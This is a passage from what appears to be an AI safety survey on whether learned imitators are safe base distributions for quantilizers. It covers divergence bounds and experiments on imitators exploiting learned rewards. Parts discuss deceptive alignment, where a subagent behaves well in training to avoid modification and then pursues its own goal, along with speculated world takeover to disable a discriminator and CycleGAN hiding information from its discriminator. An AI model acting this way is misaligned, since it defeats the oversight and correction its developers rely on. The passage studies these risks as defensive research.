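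Their reply is strong for a model trained on a wide range of human behavior but weaker for one trained on narrow recordings. In the ten-step example, the unlimited planner needs no special exceptions and may match every action in the data. The same might be true for a quantilizer trained on the records of a single occupation.

Krueger has also suggested that a neural network may learn in jumps, so it could learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning, and be dangerous in between. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small change that improves its predictions, so it would learn those limits by the end of training. The delay would do little harm in a cloned model, which does not act during training. An adversarial imitator does act, so it would need a safe simulator until it had learned the limits.

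A commenter on a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's paper raised a different objection. Perhaps no human has taken over the world because none has been able to. If so, we can infer little from the data about what a person with that ability would do. The commenter still thought imitators were probably safe, because they were unlikely to gain such powers rather than because they would have human motives. Another commenter pointed out that some people do want human extinction or mass death. A quantilizer's guarantee allows for such people if their plans are rare enough in the base distribution, but not for a change in ability, since a person's plans may have been harmless only because they would have failed.

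### Planning subroutines and what they act on

Yudkowsky has argued that a system able to simulate a human working out how to reach a goal (means-end reasoning) must contain a subroutine that can do the same. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the danger, this subroutine might discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and then take control of them.

They reply that the argument conflates two kinds of reasoning. People reason fairly well but somewhat lazily, and an imitator needs only that kind of reasoning to predict them. They also point out that a planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of available actions, and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. If an imitator simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails, the subroutine's output is a list of keystrokes stored in memory, and no computers get made unless something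 else sends the emails.

The subroutine could affect the world directly if its available actions were writing particular values into the computer's memory. But imitation training doesn't favor running the subroutine on that problem, because the people the network imitates don't face it. If a developer connected the imitator's output to a real email account, the system would carry out the plan the simulated person would have carried out, as a base distribution is meant to do.

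An imitator might also plan in order to imitate, for example by searching for the output that would best match a person. Participants in a debate about language models distinguished this from optimization that a model acquires by copying a person who plans. One participant thought the optimization in existing language models mostly came from such copying, because it is easier to get them to solve problems by imitating human problem-solving than by making a prediction depend on a hard problem.

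Cohen and Hutter address the second kind by responding to another of Yudkowsky's arguments. He argues that a good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions has accurate prediction as its goal. It might then seek control over humanity to get more resources for predicting. Cohen and Hutter reply that this component has only ever affected the computation it is part of, and that its task ends when the prediction comes out. A model in which its choices affect only that computation explains all its experience, while a model in which they also affect the outside world must also explain how they would cause effects that have never occurred. The simpler model is enough for accurate prediction, so they conclude that training does not favor the other one.

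### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues describe a worse case, which they call deceptive alignment, where a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective performs well in training so that training won't change that objective. In their example, training rewards an agent on a small grid for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent runs five times, and training can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training corrects it and it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times.

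Deceptive alignment requires an agent to have an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update, have some model of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues argue that deceptive alignment is possible, but not that it is the usual outcome.

Cohen and Hutter first object that people cite the paper for a claim it doesn't make. Its examples concern model-free reinforcement learners, which learn from the results of their own actions without a built-in model of the environment. None of the examples is an imitation learner, so they are poor evidence about imitation learning.

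They then construct the corresponding argument for imitation and dispute two of its steps. In this argument, the network contains a subagent that works out what a person would do, outputs it during training, and pursues its own goal after deployment. To do this, the subagent needs to represent itself as part of a program on Earth that will continue to exist after the next update, but its task doesn't require that. A supervised network receives a situation and outputs a prediction, and training then adjusts the network slightly. The network never observes its output changing the world, so a subagent can do its job while representing an environment that ends with the prediction.

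The other disputed step is the claim that the subagent can protect itself. The network must contain a part that computes what the human would do, called the subimitator. During training, the subagent only has to approve the subimitator's answers. A component that always outputs "yes" would do just as well, and the subagent's parameters would be more useful for improving the imitation. Training should therefore gradually remove the subagent. The subagent can't prevent this through its choice of outputs, because approving or not approving gives it far too little control over an update to many parameters.

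If the two parts share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the same result more slowly. They compare it to a network that learns to identify people in images and artists in audio recordings, then gradually loses its ability with audio if training continues on images alone. They acknowledge that this depends on the architecture and that the argument is not conclusive. The pressure toward this result also weakens as imitation improves. Once the model's probabilities match the human ones, the average cloning update is zero, so any further erosion must come from random variation between updates or from penalties on large weights.

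### Whether the replies extend to adversarial imitators

Cohen and Hutter wrote about supervised learners. They contrast these with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". Adversarial imitation fits neither description, because it uses reinforcement learning to make a policy as human-like as possible. GAIL's policy is also a model-free reinforcement learner, so the objection that Hubinger and colleagues' examples concern the wrong algorithm does not apply to it.

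| Step in the replies | Does it hold for an adversarial imitator? |
|---|---|
| People never plan by first taking over the world | Yes, because the demonstrations are the same |
| The model has to account for every recorded decision | Partly, because the policy learns only from situations it reaches |
| Imitation runs a planner only on the person's own problems | No, because planning for a higher learned reward also helps |
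| The network never observes its effects on the world | No, because each action changes the next situation |
| Nothing in training depends on what happens after the next update | Mostly, because rewards stop at the end of the episode |
| A subagent that merely approves the imitation is redundant | Only if another part already computes the human action |

Most of the failures occur because adversarial imitation credits each action with later scores, while cloning compares each step with the action the person took. In the car that learned to steer back into its lane, a planner inside the policy would be useful if it aimed for a high future score, chose among turns of the wheel, and modeled how the car moves. Turns of the wheel are real actions with observed effects, which Cohen and Hutter say supervised imitation does not involve.

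Such a planner would search for outcomes that look human, so an accurate discriminator would still keep its behavior close to the human distribution. One respondent to Krueger relied on this, much as Christiano did in arguing that a catastrophe would let the discriminator identify the machine. But the respondent conceded that a discriminator without access to the imitator's internal states might miss subtler ways of gaining control. Krueger answered that indistinguishable imitation is not realistic for systems built in the coming decades.

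Adversarial imitation also gives the policy less training in situations it avoids. Cloning penalizes bad predictions about emergencies whenever the recordings include them, but an adversarial imitator that has learned to stay out of emergencies gets almost no updates about how to behave in them. A planner with inhuman goals in emergencies could therefore persist, even though the demonstrations contradict it.

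Deceptive alignment remains harder to produce than planning within an episode. If each episode starts afresh, as in most research tasks, training does not reward a policy for pursuing outcomes in later ones. The discriminator does connect episodes, because it retrains on the policy's past behavior. One critic of Christiano's imitation game suggested that the imitator would have an incentive to take over the world and shut the discriminator off, then withdrew the claim for current adversarial networks. The usual update treats the discriminator as fixed, so it never rewards the policy for influencing how the discriminator changes. An objective that spans updates could still arise by accident, but adversarial training does not specifically favor it.

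If a subagent did arise in an adversarial imitator, training might be slower to remove it. The redundancy argument assumes that a subimitator already produces the human action, which leaves the subagent nothing to do. But in an adversarial imitator, a planner may produce the behavior itself by working out at each step what will score well. Training would then preserve the planner, because replacing it with a constant "yes" would destroy the imitation. Training would also do little to change the planner's ultimate goal as long as its behavior stayed the same.

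Some of these differences disappear if the discriminator scores a complete plan before anyone carries it out, as in Christiano's game. The policy then takes one action, receives one score, and never observes an effect on the world during training, so the arguments about what a subagent would represent apply almost unchanged. However, the score still doesn't reveal what the person would have written. A policy can therefore do better by searching for plans the discriminator will accept, whether or not the person being imitated was a planner.

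## What the quantilizer's guarantee requires of a learned base distribution

The 1/q bound holds for any base distribution, however it was trained, because a quantilizer never makes a plan more than 1/q times as likely as the base does. Write h(x) for the probability that a person would carry out plan x, and m(x) for the imitator's probability. A quantilizer that samples from the imitator satisfies:

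E_Q[c] ≤ E_m[c]/q

The evidence that ordinary behavior is safe concerns E_h[c], the expected cost of what people do. Accident statistics, for example, cover human drivers but not a network trained to imitate them. The inference from low human cost to low imitator cost can therefore fail. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it warned that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of base distribution.

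Developers could also test the imitator directly. With q = 0.01, keeping the quantilizer's probability of disaster below 1% requires an imitator whose own probability is below one in 10,000. About 30,000 sampled plans without a disaster would establish this with 95% confidence, and the result would cover every utility function that the quantilizer might later use. But the testers would have to recognize a disaster, and the theorem is meant to cover harms that nobody has thought to list. Most arguments for a learned base therefore rely on its resemblance to people, and how much protection that resemblance provides depends on how one measures it.

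### A cap on the density ratio

The best case is an imitator that never makes any plan more than K times as likely as people do. Then m(x) ≤ K·h(x) for every plan. Multiplying by the cost and summing over plans gives:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_m[c]/q ≤ K·E_h[c]/q

With K = 2 and q = 0.01, a disaster that people cause one time in a million has a probability of at most one in 5,000 under the quantilizer. An operator who knows K can restore the original ceiling of one in 10,000 by raising q to 0.02, but the quantilizer then selects less strongly for utility.

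This version needs no limit on how bad a disaster can be. It is also the weakest requirement that makes the guarantee cover every possible cost, because an adversary can always put the whole cost on the plan with the largest density ratio.

Nobody can verify such a cap from recordings alone. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) point out in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that it is impossible to tell from a finite number of samples which actions a demonstrator might take. Without further assumptions, the only safe upper bound on some measures of the imitator's error is infinity. Some designs, such as Bayesian imitators that hand over to a person when unsure, aim to limit the imitator's probabilities by other means.

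The cap also assumes that cost is never negative. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to plans that can have hidden benefits of up to some amount b. If people's hidden harms and benefits cancel on average, a q-quantilizer's expected hidden loss can still be as high as b(1 − q)/q, which is 99b at q = 0.01. If the imitator's density ratio can reach 2, the limit rises to 199b. A learned base can lose the benefits that offset the harms without making any single plan much more common.

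### Total variation and a maximum cost

The total variation distance δ between two distributions is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other. It equals half the sum of |m(x) − h(x)| over all plans. Call the probability that the imitator has in excess of people's "stray". If no plan can cost more than C, a stray amount δ adds at most δC to the expected cost:

E_m[c] ≤ E_h[c] + δC

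E_Q[c] ≤ (E_h[c] + δC)/q

The maximum cost C is necessary because a small δ still allows the imitator some plans that people never carry out.

Take a disaster with a cost of 1, a human probability of one in a million, and q = 0.01:

| Total variation distance δ | Ceiling on the quantilizer's probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 |
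| 0.01 | None, since the formula gives 1 |

An error of one part in a thousand raises the ceiling from 0.0001 to about 0.1. Nearly all of the new ceiling comes from the imitator's errors, so it would still be about 0.1 if people caused the disaster once in a trillion attempts instead of once in a million.

The quantilizer reaches this ceiling if the stray plans are all disasters and all score higher on utility than anything a person would do.

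A δ of 0.001 is a very close match by ordinary standards. Given equal numbers of human and imitated plans, the best possible discriminator classifies 1/2 + δ/2 of them correctly, or 50.05%. Distinguishing this accuracy from chance would take about four million guesses.

GAIL lowers the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

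δ ≤ √(2·JS)

If the JS divergence is 0.0001 nats, δ can be as large as 0.014. The upper bound on the probability would then be 1.4, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

That calculation is too pessimistic for a rare disaster. At this JS divergence, δ can reach 0.014 only if the two distributions differ on something common, as when people turn left half the time and the imitator turns left 51.4% of the time. For an event with a human probability of one in a million, the same divergence allows the imitator a probability of at most about 0.0003. The ceiling on the quantilizer's probability of that event is then 3%, which is a nontrivial bound but still 300 times the ceiling with real people as the base.

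An imitator can match recorded driving closely on average and still have frequent accidents. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, trained imitators of highway driving on about 1,500 car trajectories filmed by drones. Of all the methods they compared, ordinary GAIL stayed closest to the recorded paths, yet its cars crashed or left the road in 11% to 13% of runs. The rates were no better, at 11% and 22%, when the reward included a penalty for collisions. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the imitator, which probably made crashes more frequent than they would be in real traffic.

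Geiger and Straehle's own method had no crashes but followed the recordings somewhat less closely. It allows only actions that leave the car a safe fallback, such as an emergency stop, however badly the other drivers behave. A hard constraint like this bounds the harm the imitator can do, however far it is from the human distribution. But it works only for harms that someone can define in advance, and those are the less worrying ones for a quantilizer.

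### Matching only what the discriminator can measure

A real discriminator compares the averages of those functions that it can represent. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) analyzes GAIL in these terms. Its measure of distance is the largest difference between the demonstrator's average reward and the imitator's, over all the reward functions in some class F. If that distance is at most ε, then for every cost function c in F:

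E_Q[c] ≤ (E_h[c] + ε)/q

There may be no protection against a cost outside F. Suppose a discriminator can represent only multiples of speed. People drive at 50 km/h on every trip, while the imitator drives at 10 km/h on half of its trips and at 90 km/h on the rest. The average speeds are equal, so ε is zero, and any harm proportional to speed is the same on average for both. But if serious crashes happen only above 80 km/h, the imitator risks one on half of its trips, while people never do.

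The guarantee partly covers a cost c that is close to the class F. If some function in F differs from c by at most η on every plan, the imitator's expected cost exceeds the human's by at most ε + 2η. This helps with harms that grow gradually. But a disaster has a cost of 1 on a few plans and 0 on the rest. A function that gives those few plans the same score as similar harmless ones is off by at least 1/2 on one or the other, so 2η is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous.

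*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives the extreme case, in which F contains only constant functions and the measured distance is always zero, however badly the imitator behaves. A richer class of discriminators can remedy this, but according to the same paper, a simpler class reduces the error from having a limited number of demonstrations. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) likewise finds that, with the same demonstrations and training error, its bound on the distance grows with the complexity of the discriminators. More data eases this conflict, but with a fixed set of recordings, developers can cover more kinds of harm only by accepting a looser bound.

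### The two directions of the KL divergence

The KL divergence changes when the two distributions swap places. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that behavioral cloning minimizes the divergence from human to imitator, and AIRL the divergence from imitator to human:

Human to imitator: Σ h(x)·log(h(x)/m(x))

Imitator to human: Σ m(x)·log(m(x)/h(x))

The first sum weights each term by its human probability, so plans that no person would carry out contribute nothing directly. They affect the sum only by leaving less probability for human plans. If an imitator gives a share s of its probability to such plans and divides the rest among human plans in the same proportions as people do, the divergence is −log(1 − s). At a divergence of 0.1 nats, s is about 9.5%.

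The second sum weights each term by the imitator's own probability, so it is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to a plan that people never carry out. If a disaster has a human probability of one in a million, an imitator with a divergence of 0.1 nats can assign it a probability of at most about 1.2%. That is one eighth of what cloning's divergence allows, but still more than enough to fill the top 1% from which a 0.01-quantilizer samples.

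The family of measures in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* includes stricter ones than the imitator-to-human KL divergence, which has order 1. The measure of order 2 is the logarithm of the imitator's average density ratio, and the one of infinite order is the logarithm of the largest. For the same one-in-a-million disaster and q = 0.01, the limits are:

| Measure | Highest imitator probability of disaster at 0.1 nats | Quantilizer's ceiling at 0.1 nats | Level needed for a 1% ceiling, in nats |
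|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 26% | None | 0.00003 |
| KL, human to imitator | 9.5% | None | 0.00009 |
| KL, imitator to human | 1.2% | None | 0.00036 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.033% | 3.3% | 0.01 |
| Rényi, infinite order | 0.00011% | 0.011% | 4.6 |

The first row looks worse than it is, since the JS divergence never exceeds 0.69 and a value of 0.1 is a fairly poor match. In the last column, which allows a fairer comparison, the two KL divergences differ by a factor of only four, while the infinite-order measure can be more than 10,000 times as large as either. Controlling the density ratio therefore helps far more than choosing the better KL direction.

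We can't tell from training curves whether an imitator has reached these levels. The cloning loss equals the human-to-imitator divergence plus the entropy of human behavior, which nobody knows. A loss of 2.3 nats might consist entirely of human unpredictability, or it might include 0.1 nats of error. For adversarial methods, Ke and colleagues show that a discriminator yields only a lower bound on the divergence. In their tests, estimates of the JS and human-to-imitator divergences were often well below the true values.

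The direction of the divergence matters more when the imitator cannot closely match the demonstrator. Ke and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A cloned policy that can produce only small variations around one steering angle will average the two and hit the obstacle. They also tested a demonstrator who chooses two actions equally often, with an imitator limited to three policies. Two of the policies each always take one of the demonstrator's actions, and the third is a mixture that includes an action the demonstrator never takes. Minimizing either the human-to-imitator or the JS divergence selected the mixture, while minimizing the imitator-to-human divergence selected one of the demonstrator's own actions. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* notes that researchers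 often argue for the imitator-to-human direction for this kind of reason.

GAIL is harder to classify. Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, call it inherently mode-seeking, meaning that it tends to settle on a few of the demonstrated behaviors. Ke and colleagues find that the JS divergence can lead either to this or to unsafe averaging, depending on the task, the demonstrations and the starting point. A developer who needs an imitator that errs by leaving out demonstrated behaviors therefore can't rely on GAIL.

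Benchmark scores also don't show which direction an imitator errs in. Ghasemipour and colleagues created FAIRL by changing AIRL's reward so that it minimized the human-to-imitator divergence. With an optimal discriminator, FAIRL's reward is −(h/m)·log(h/m), where h and m are now the frequencies of a state-action pair. The reward is zero for a pair that the imitator visits exactly as often as the demonstrator, and 0.007 for one that it visits 1,000 times too often. AIRL's reward for the second pair would be −6.9. FAIRL's reward therefore does almost nothing to discourage stray behavior directly, yet FAIRL performed about as well as AIRL on four simulated movement tasks. With four demonstrations of a running robot, both scored about 8,000 and cloning scored below zero. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that the advantage over cloning comes from matching the states that the demonstrator visits,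 whichever direction of the divergence is minimized. Their demonstrators were trained policies with little variety, so the test is weak evidence about stray plans.

Mode-seeking can make a quantilizer less useful. An imitator with an imitator-to-human divergence of 0.1 nats can omit 9.5% of human behavior and reproduce the rest in the right proportions. None of its density ratios exceeds 1.11, so as a base it is nearly as safe as the human distribution. But the missing 9.5% could include the entire top 1% by utility, which contains the plans that make a quantilizer worth building. Cloning's divergence, from human to imitator, would be infinite if the imitator gave zero probability to any plan that people carry out. Usefulness is therefore a reason to prefer cloning's divergence, even though safety favors the imitator-to-human one.

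*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a related failure. If an AI system can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not the way people do, its imitation of a person will rarely complete a puzzle. A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its base distribution will rarely complete one either, unless q is very small.

### Step frequencies and complete plans

The bounds so far compare complete plans, but GAIL and AIRL compare occupancy measures, which can match perfectly even when the plans are very different.

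The couriers who pass the same junction twice, and their imitator without memory, are a simple example:

| Plan | People | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right, left | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right, right | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The total variation distance is zero between the occupancy measures and one half between the plans. If left-right scores highest on utility, any quantilizer with q up to 0.25 will always choose it, although no courier ever does. With ten passes instead of two, a courier would follow only one in 512 of the imitator's plans.

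Mixing routes may be harmless for couriers, but mixing medicines could be harmful. Suppose each patient gets a morning and an evening prescription, each for one of two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. Each doctor prescribes the same drug both times, but the imitator prescribes the dangerous combination to half of its patients.

Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between occupancy measures is never larger than the divergence between complete trajectories. A small occupancy divergence is therefore necessary but not sufficient for matching plans. They add that people care about the trajectory distribution, but that methods use state-action frequencies instead because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length.

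Matching occupancy is enough when a plan's cost is the sum of its steps' costs, because equal occupancy then means equal expected cost. Fuel consumption adds up this way, but the danger of combining two drugs doesn't. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) makes a similar distinction, in which matching the distribution at each time step controls costs that add up over time, while other costs require matching the joint distribution of the whole trajectory. The paper's results also assume that the cost changes smoothly with the trajectory, which excludes disasters with a sharp threshold.

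Even when costs add up across steps, the bound weakens as plans get longer. Geiger and Straehle prove that if the total variation distance between two occupancy measures is ε, the expected total costs over T steps differ by at most 2εT times the maximum cost of a step. The factor of 2 is needed only if costs can be negative. With plans of 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001, the imitator could include one disastrous step in every plan, since a single step is only a thousandth of the plan. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a disaster in every plan, even before the quantilizer divides it by q.

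Behavioral cloning has the advantage that its loss measures the divergence between complete plans, if the model sees the full history. But its errors also add up over steps. An average divergence of 0.0001 nats per step comes to 0.1 nats over 1,000 steps, at which point the guarantee gives no useful bound for a 0.01-quantilizer.

Adversarial methods can avoid the couriers' problem if the imitator has a memory and the discriminator judges complete trajectories. The problem also disappears if people's choices depend only on the current state. But in most tasks that would justify a quantilizer, such as research or running a business, people's choices depend heavily on what they did before.

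### Random errors and errors on high-scoring plans

A total variation distance gives the amount of stray probability but not where it falls. Let t be the share of stray plans that end up in the top fraction q by utility. These plans then make up a fraction δt/q of what the quantilizer chooses. For δ = 0.001 and q = 0.01:

| Share of stray plans in the top 1% by utility | Stray share of the quantilizer's choices |
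|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1%, the same as for plans in general | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| All | 10% |

If errors are unrelated to utility, quantilizing doesn't make them more common. It also removes low-utility errors, such as the cloned driver's collision with the obstacle if utility depends on finishing the race.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes it possible to compare two errors of the same size. A text generator has three possible outputs, and a flawed reward combines how acceptable an output really is with a spurious feature that output C happens to have:

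| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is informative about common outputs, since A beats B on both reward and acceptability, but it is highest for C. The paper uses this example to show how strong optimization concentrates on a rare, bad output that scores well. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does better, choosing C 20% of the time and A 80% of the time. This raises average acceptability from 0.74 under the base distribution to 0.80.

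Suppose an imitator of this generator misplaces 0.02 of its probability. If the error moves 0.02 from A to B, the top tenth still contains the same outputs in the same proportions, and average acceptability stays at 0.80. If the error instead takes 0.01 from each of A and B and doubles the probability of C, the quantilizer chooses C 40% of the time, and average acceptability falls to 0.70, which is lower than without any selection. The total variation distance between the imitator and the generator is 0.02 in both cases.

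*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N sampling is just as sensitive to the base probability of a rare exploit. If one plan in 1,000 is an exploit and exploits outrank everything else, best-of-100 returns one about 9.5% of the time. If one plan in a million is an exploit, it returns one about once in 10,000 batches.

An optimizing base can therefore matter in two ways. It may only reweight things that people do. For example, if an imitator reproduces the most profitable tenth of human plans in their original relative proportions, its density ratio never exceeds 10, and a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks these plans by profit behaves exactly like a 0.001-quantilizer with people as its base. The optimization reduces the safety margin by a known amount, and a larger q would restore it. The optimization may instead reach plans that people never carry out.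 No choice of K covers those plans, and the ceiling then depends on δ, on the maximum cost and, in practice, on t.

Cloning doesn't select errors by their consequences, so there is no general reason to expect its errors to have high utility. The exception is Krueger's planner without a horizon limit, whose errors would be unusually effective plans. Adversarial imitation does select by consequences, but it does so using the learned reward, which may not agree with the quantilizer's utility function. The two seem likely to agree when the demonstrators are good at the task and the discriminator's output depends mostly on results. A plan that achieves a human-looking success by nonhuman means would then keep a high learned reward, and it would rank near the top under a utility function that measures the same success. If the utility function measures something the demonstrators were not trying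 to achieve, t may be no higher than for random errors.

Reinforcement learning can also make an imitator's errors less harmful. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies imitators that can't reproduce everything the expert does, for instance because a robot's body differs from a person's. Such an imitator has to make some mistakes, and the paper argues that it needs to interact with the environment to learn which ones are harmful and lead to further errors. A cloned driving policy that has never left the lane hasn't learned that a small drift is worse near a barrier than on an empty road, whereas one that has practiced might have.

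This is an advantage for costs that the learned reward reflects, such as leaving the road, but not for costs it misses, which a quantilizer's guarantee also has to cover. The bounds don't determine whether adversarial training raises or lowers t overall, so that is an empirical question. One way to estimate the effect would be to rank a large sample of an imitator's plans by several utility functions, and compare the share of plans that no demonstrator would have carried out in the top 1% with the share in the whole sample.

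## Experiments on imitators that exploit their learned rewards

Experimenters have mostly measured how well imitators perform and, when the results were strange, looked for the cause in the learned reward. They have rarely counted an imitator's inhuman plans or ranked them by utility. In older studies on simulated robots and games, researchers found several flaws in learned rewards that reinforcement learning exploits, and some of these have since been corrected. In 2025 and 2026, researchers moved to language models, where the main question is whether retraining the discriminator is enough to stop the exploitation.

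### Rewards for longer or shorter episodes

When an episode ends, the imitator stops collecting rewards, which has the same effect as earning zero from then on. Regardless of the demonstrations, the imitator therefore gains by prolonging the episode if every step earns a positive reward, as under the GAIL formula, and by ending it quickly if every step earns a negative reward.

One experiment in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* isolated this effect by using an untrained discriminator that output one half for every state and action, so each step earned the same positive reward. The agent saw no demonstrations, but it still learned to control a simulated hopping robot well enough to score about 1,000 points, a third of the demonstrator's score and more than behavioral cloning achieved. Episodes in this task end when the robot falls, so a constant reward for continuing was enough to teach the agent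 to keep it upright, and a good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence of imitation.

The same incentive can keep an imitator from finishing a task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* gives an example in which the demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. If the imitator instead goes back to state 1 once before finishing, an optimal discriminator gives it no reward for the step back, but it then collects the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 a second time. At a discount factor of 0.99, its total reward is 2.44, compared with 1.78 for copying the demonstrator.

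This failure also occurred with human data. People wearing virtual reality headsets guided a simulated robot arm to reach for blocks or push them together. Given 600 of these demonstrations, an imitator trained on the GAIL reward failed completely. Orsini and colleagues later found that the same reward formula worked best with human demonstrations, so the problem was probably the way episodes ended rather than a poor fit to human behavior. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* fixed the problem by treating "the episode is over" as a state with its own learned reward. People reach that state and the untrained imitator doesn't, so the discriminator can reward finishing. With this change, the arm quickly learned the tasks.

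The fix works less well when an episode can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* compared reward formulas in five small grid worlds, using a trained agent as the demonstrator. In the first two worlds, an episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, a mistake can also end it, such as opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table gives the share of 60 test episodes in which the imitator completed the task:

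| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Red door among four | Red door, then blue | Room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for ended episodes | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D), either sign | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

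The constant negative reward contains no information about the demonstrator. It still produced a perfect score in the empty room, because the agent could only stop losing points by reaching the goal. When a mistake could also end the episode, the same incentive led the agent to make mistakes. In the world with four doors, it apparently opened whichever door was nearest. In the world where it had to open a red door before a blue one, it never completed the task, although the demonstrator always did.

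The AIRL formula in the last row did best, since it can penalize a wrong step as well as reward a right one. But 3% to 9% of its episodes still failed in the three worlds where a mistake can end the episode. A 0.01-quantilizer samples from the top 1% of episodes. If the failed episodes ended quickly and the utility function rewarded speed, they might fill that 1%, and the quantilizer would then choose only failures.

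The problem persists in newer work. Chirra and colleagues gave their simulated robots episodes of fixed length, which removes the incentive, but doing the same in simplified arcade games made performance much worse. With variable episodes, the AIRL formula and log D both did poorly in the games. Chirra and colleagues think the agents learned to end the game early because these rewards were mostly negative. This fits an explanation in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the discriminator easily recognizes the imitator early in training, so even a formula that can take either sign gives mostly negative rewards. Chirra and colleagues' search found a formula that only takes values between 0 and 1, so it still favors long episodes.

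A quantilizer's base distribution could avoid this bias if the discriminator scored each complete plan only once, because a longer plan would then receive no extra reward.

### Details that discriminators overuse or miss

A discriminator can also recognize an imitator by something unrelated to the task. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* explains why this gets worse during training. At first the imitator behaves badly, and the discriminator can identify it by its behavior. As the behavior improves, the discriminator relies more on other differences, such as the brightness of the image or the starting positions of objects. The imitator can't change these, so it can no longer use the reward to improve.

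The experiments used camera images of simulated robot arms, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. Ordinary GAIL failed at tasks such as stacking blocks, even though nobody had deliberately added misleading details. A GAIL agent that could lift a block failed when two irrelevant blocks were also on the table.

The proposed remedy trains the discriminator not to distinguish human from imitator episodes by their early frames, recorded before either has begun the task. It also ends the imitator's episodes soon after it starts to succeed, so that success stays rare in the imitator's data and the discriminator continues to treat it as a sign of a human. With both changes, imitators matched the human demonstrators on four tasks.

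A robot arm that achieves nothing is a fairly harmless error for a quantilizer, but the remedy may be more concerning. An imitator that already succeeds as often as people do can still get more reward by succeeding more often, because the discriminator is shown too few of its successes. In a test where the demonstrator's gripper had a different color from the imitator's, the imitator outperformed the demonstrators. The remedy therefore makes the system more useful partly by giving up on an exact match with the demonstrators. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead regularizes the discriminator to favor features that generalize beyond the training set.

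Discriminators can also miss information that matters. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) examines CycleGAN, an image system that can learn to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. A discriminator checks that the maps look real, and a separate objective requires the system to recover the original photograph from the map, including details that street maps leave out. The system learned to hide those details in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern that people can barely see.

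The separate objective created the incentive to hide information, and the discriminator failed to prevent the hiding. The result therefore supports the hidden-message argument for imitators that also receive a task reward, but it is not evidence that a system trained only to resemble people would hide anything.

### Rare failures and estimated density ratios

*RAIL* (Santara et al., 2017) examines the whole range of outcomes instead of the average. On several simulated control tasks, very bad runs were more frequent or more severe for GAIL imitators than for their demonstrators. Adding a penalty for the worst outcomes reduced the difference. Geiger and Straehle's crash-prone driving imitators fit the same pattern.

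The demonstrators in *RAIL* were trained agents, as in most of this research. Orsini and colleagues also concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods tuned on them may do badly when people are the demonstrators. One difference is that people vary more. Chirra and colleagues report that policies trained with their discovered reward chose actions less randomly than GAIL's, much like an agent trained on the task's true reward. They consider this an advantage, and it probably is when the demonstrator is such an agent. But an imitator of people that settled on a few choices could lose the rare plans that make a quantilizer useful.

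Chirra and colleagues also come close to measuring density ratios. While training on a simplified version of *Space Invaders*, they recorded the discriminator's estimate of log(h/m) for the state-action pairs the imitator visited, where h is the demonstrator's frequency and m is the imitator's. Many estimates fell between −1 and 0, meaning the imitator visited those pairs up to 2.7 times as often as the demonstrator. A long tail reached about −2, or 7.4 times as often.

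If no complete plan were more than 7.4 times too common, a quantilizer would keep most of its protection. But these ratios are for single steps and can multiply over a whole game. The estimates also seem much too low. Chirra and colleagues associate values near −2 with random play, which must often lead to situations that a skilled player almost never reaches, so the true ratios there would be enormous. A discriminator can give a useful training signal even when its estimates of the density ratio are unusable.

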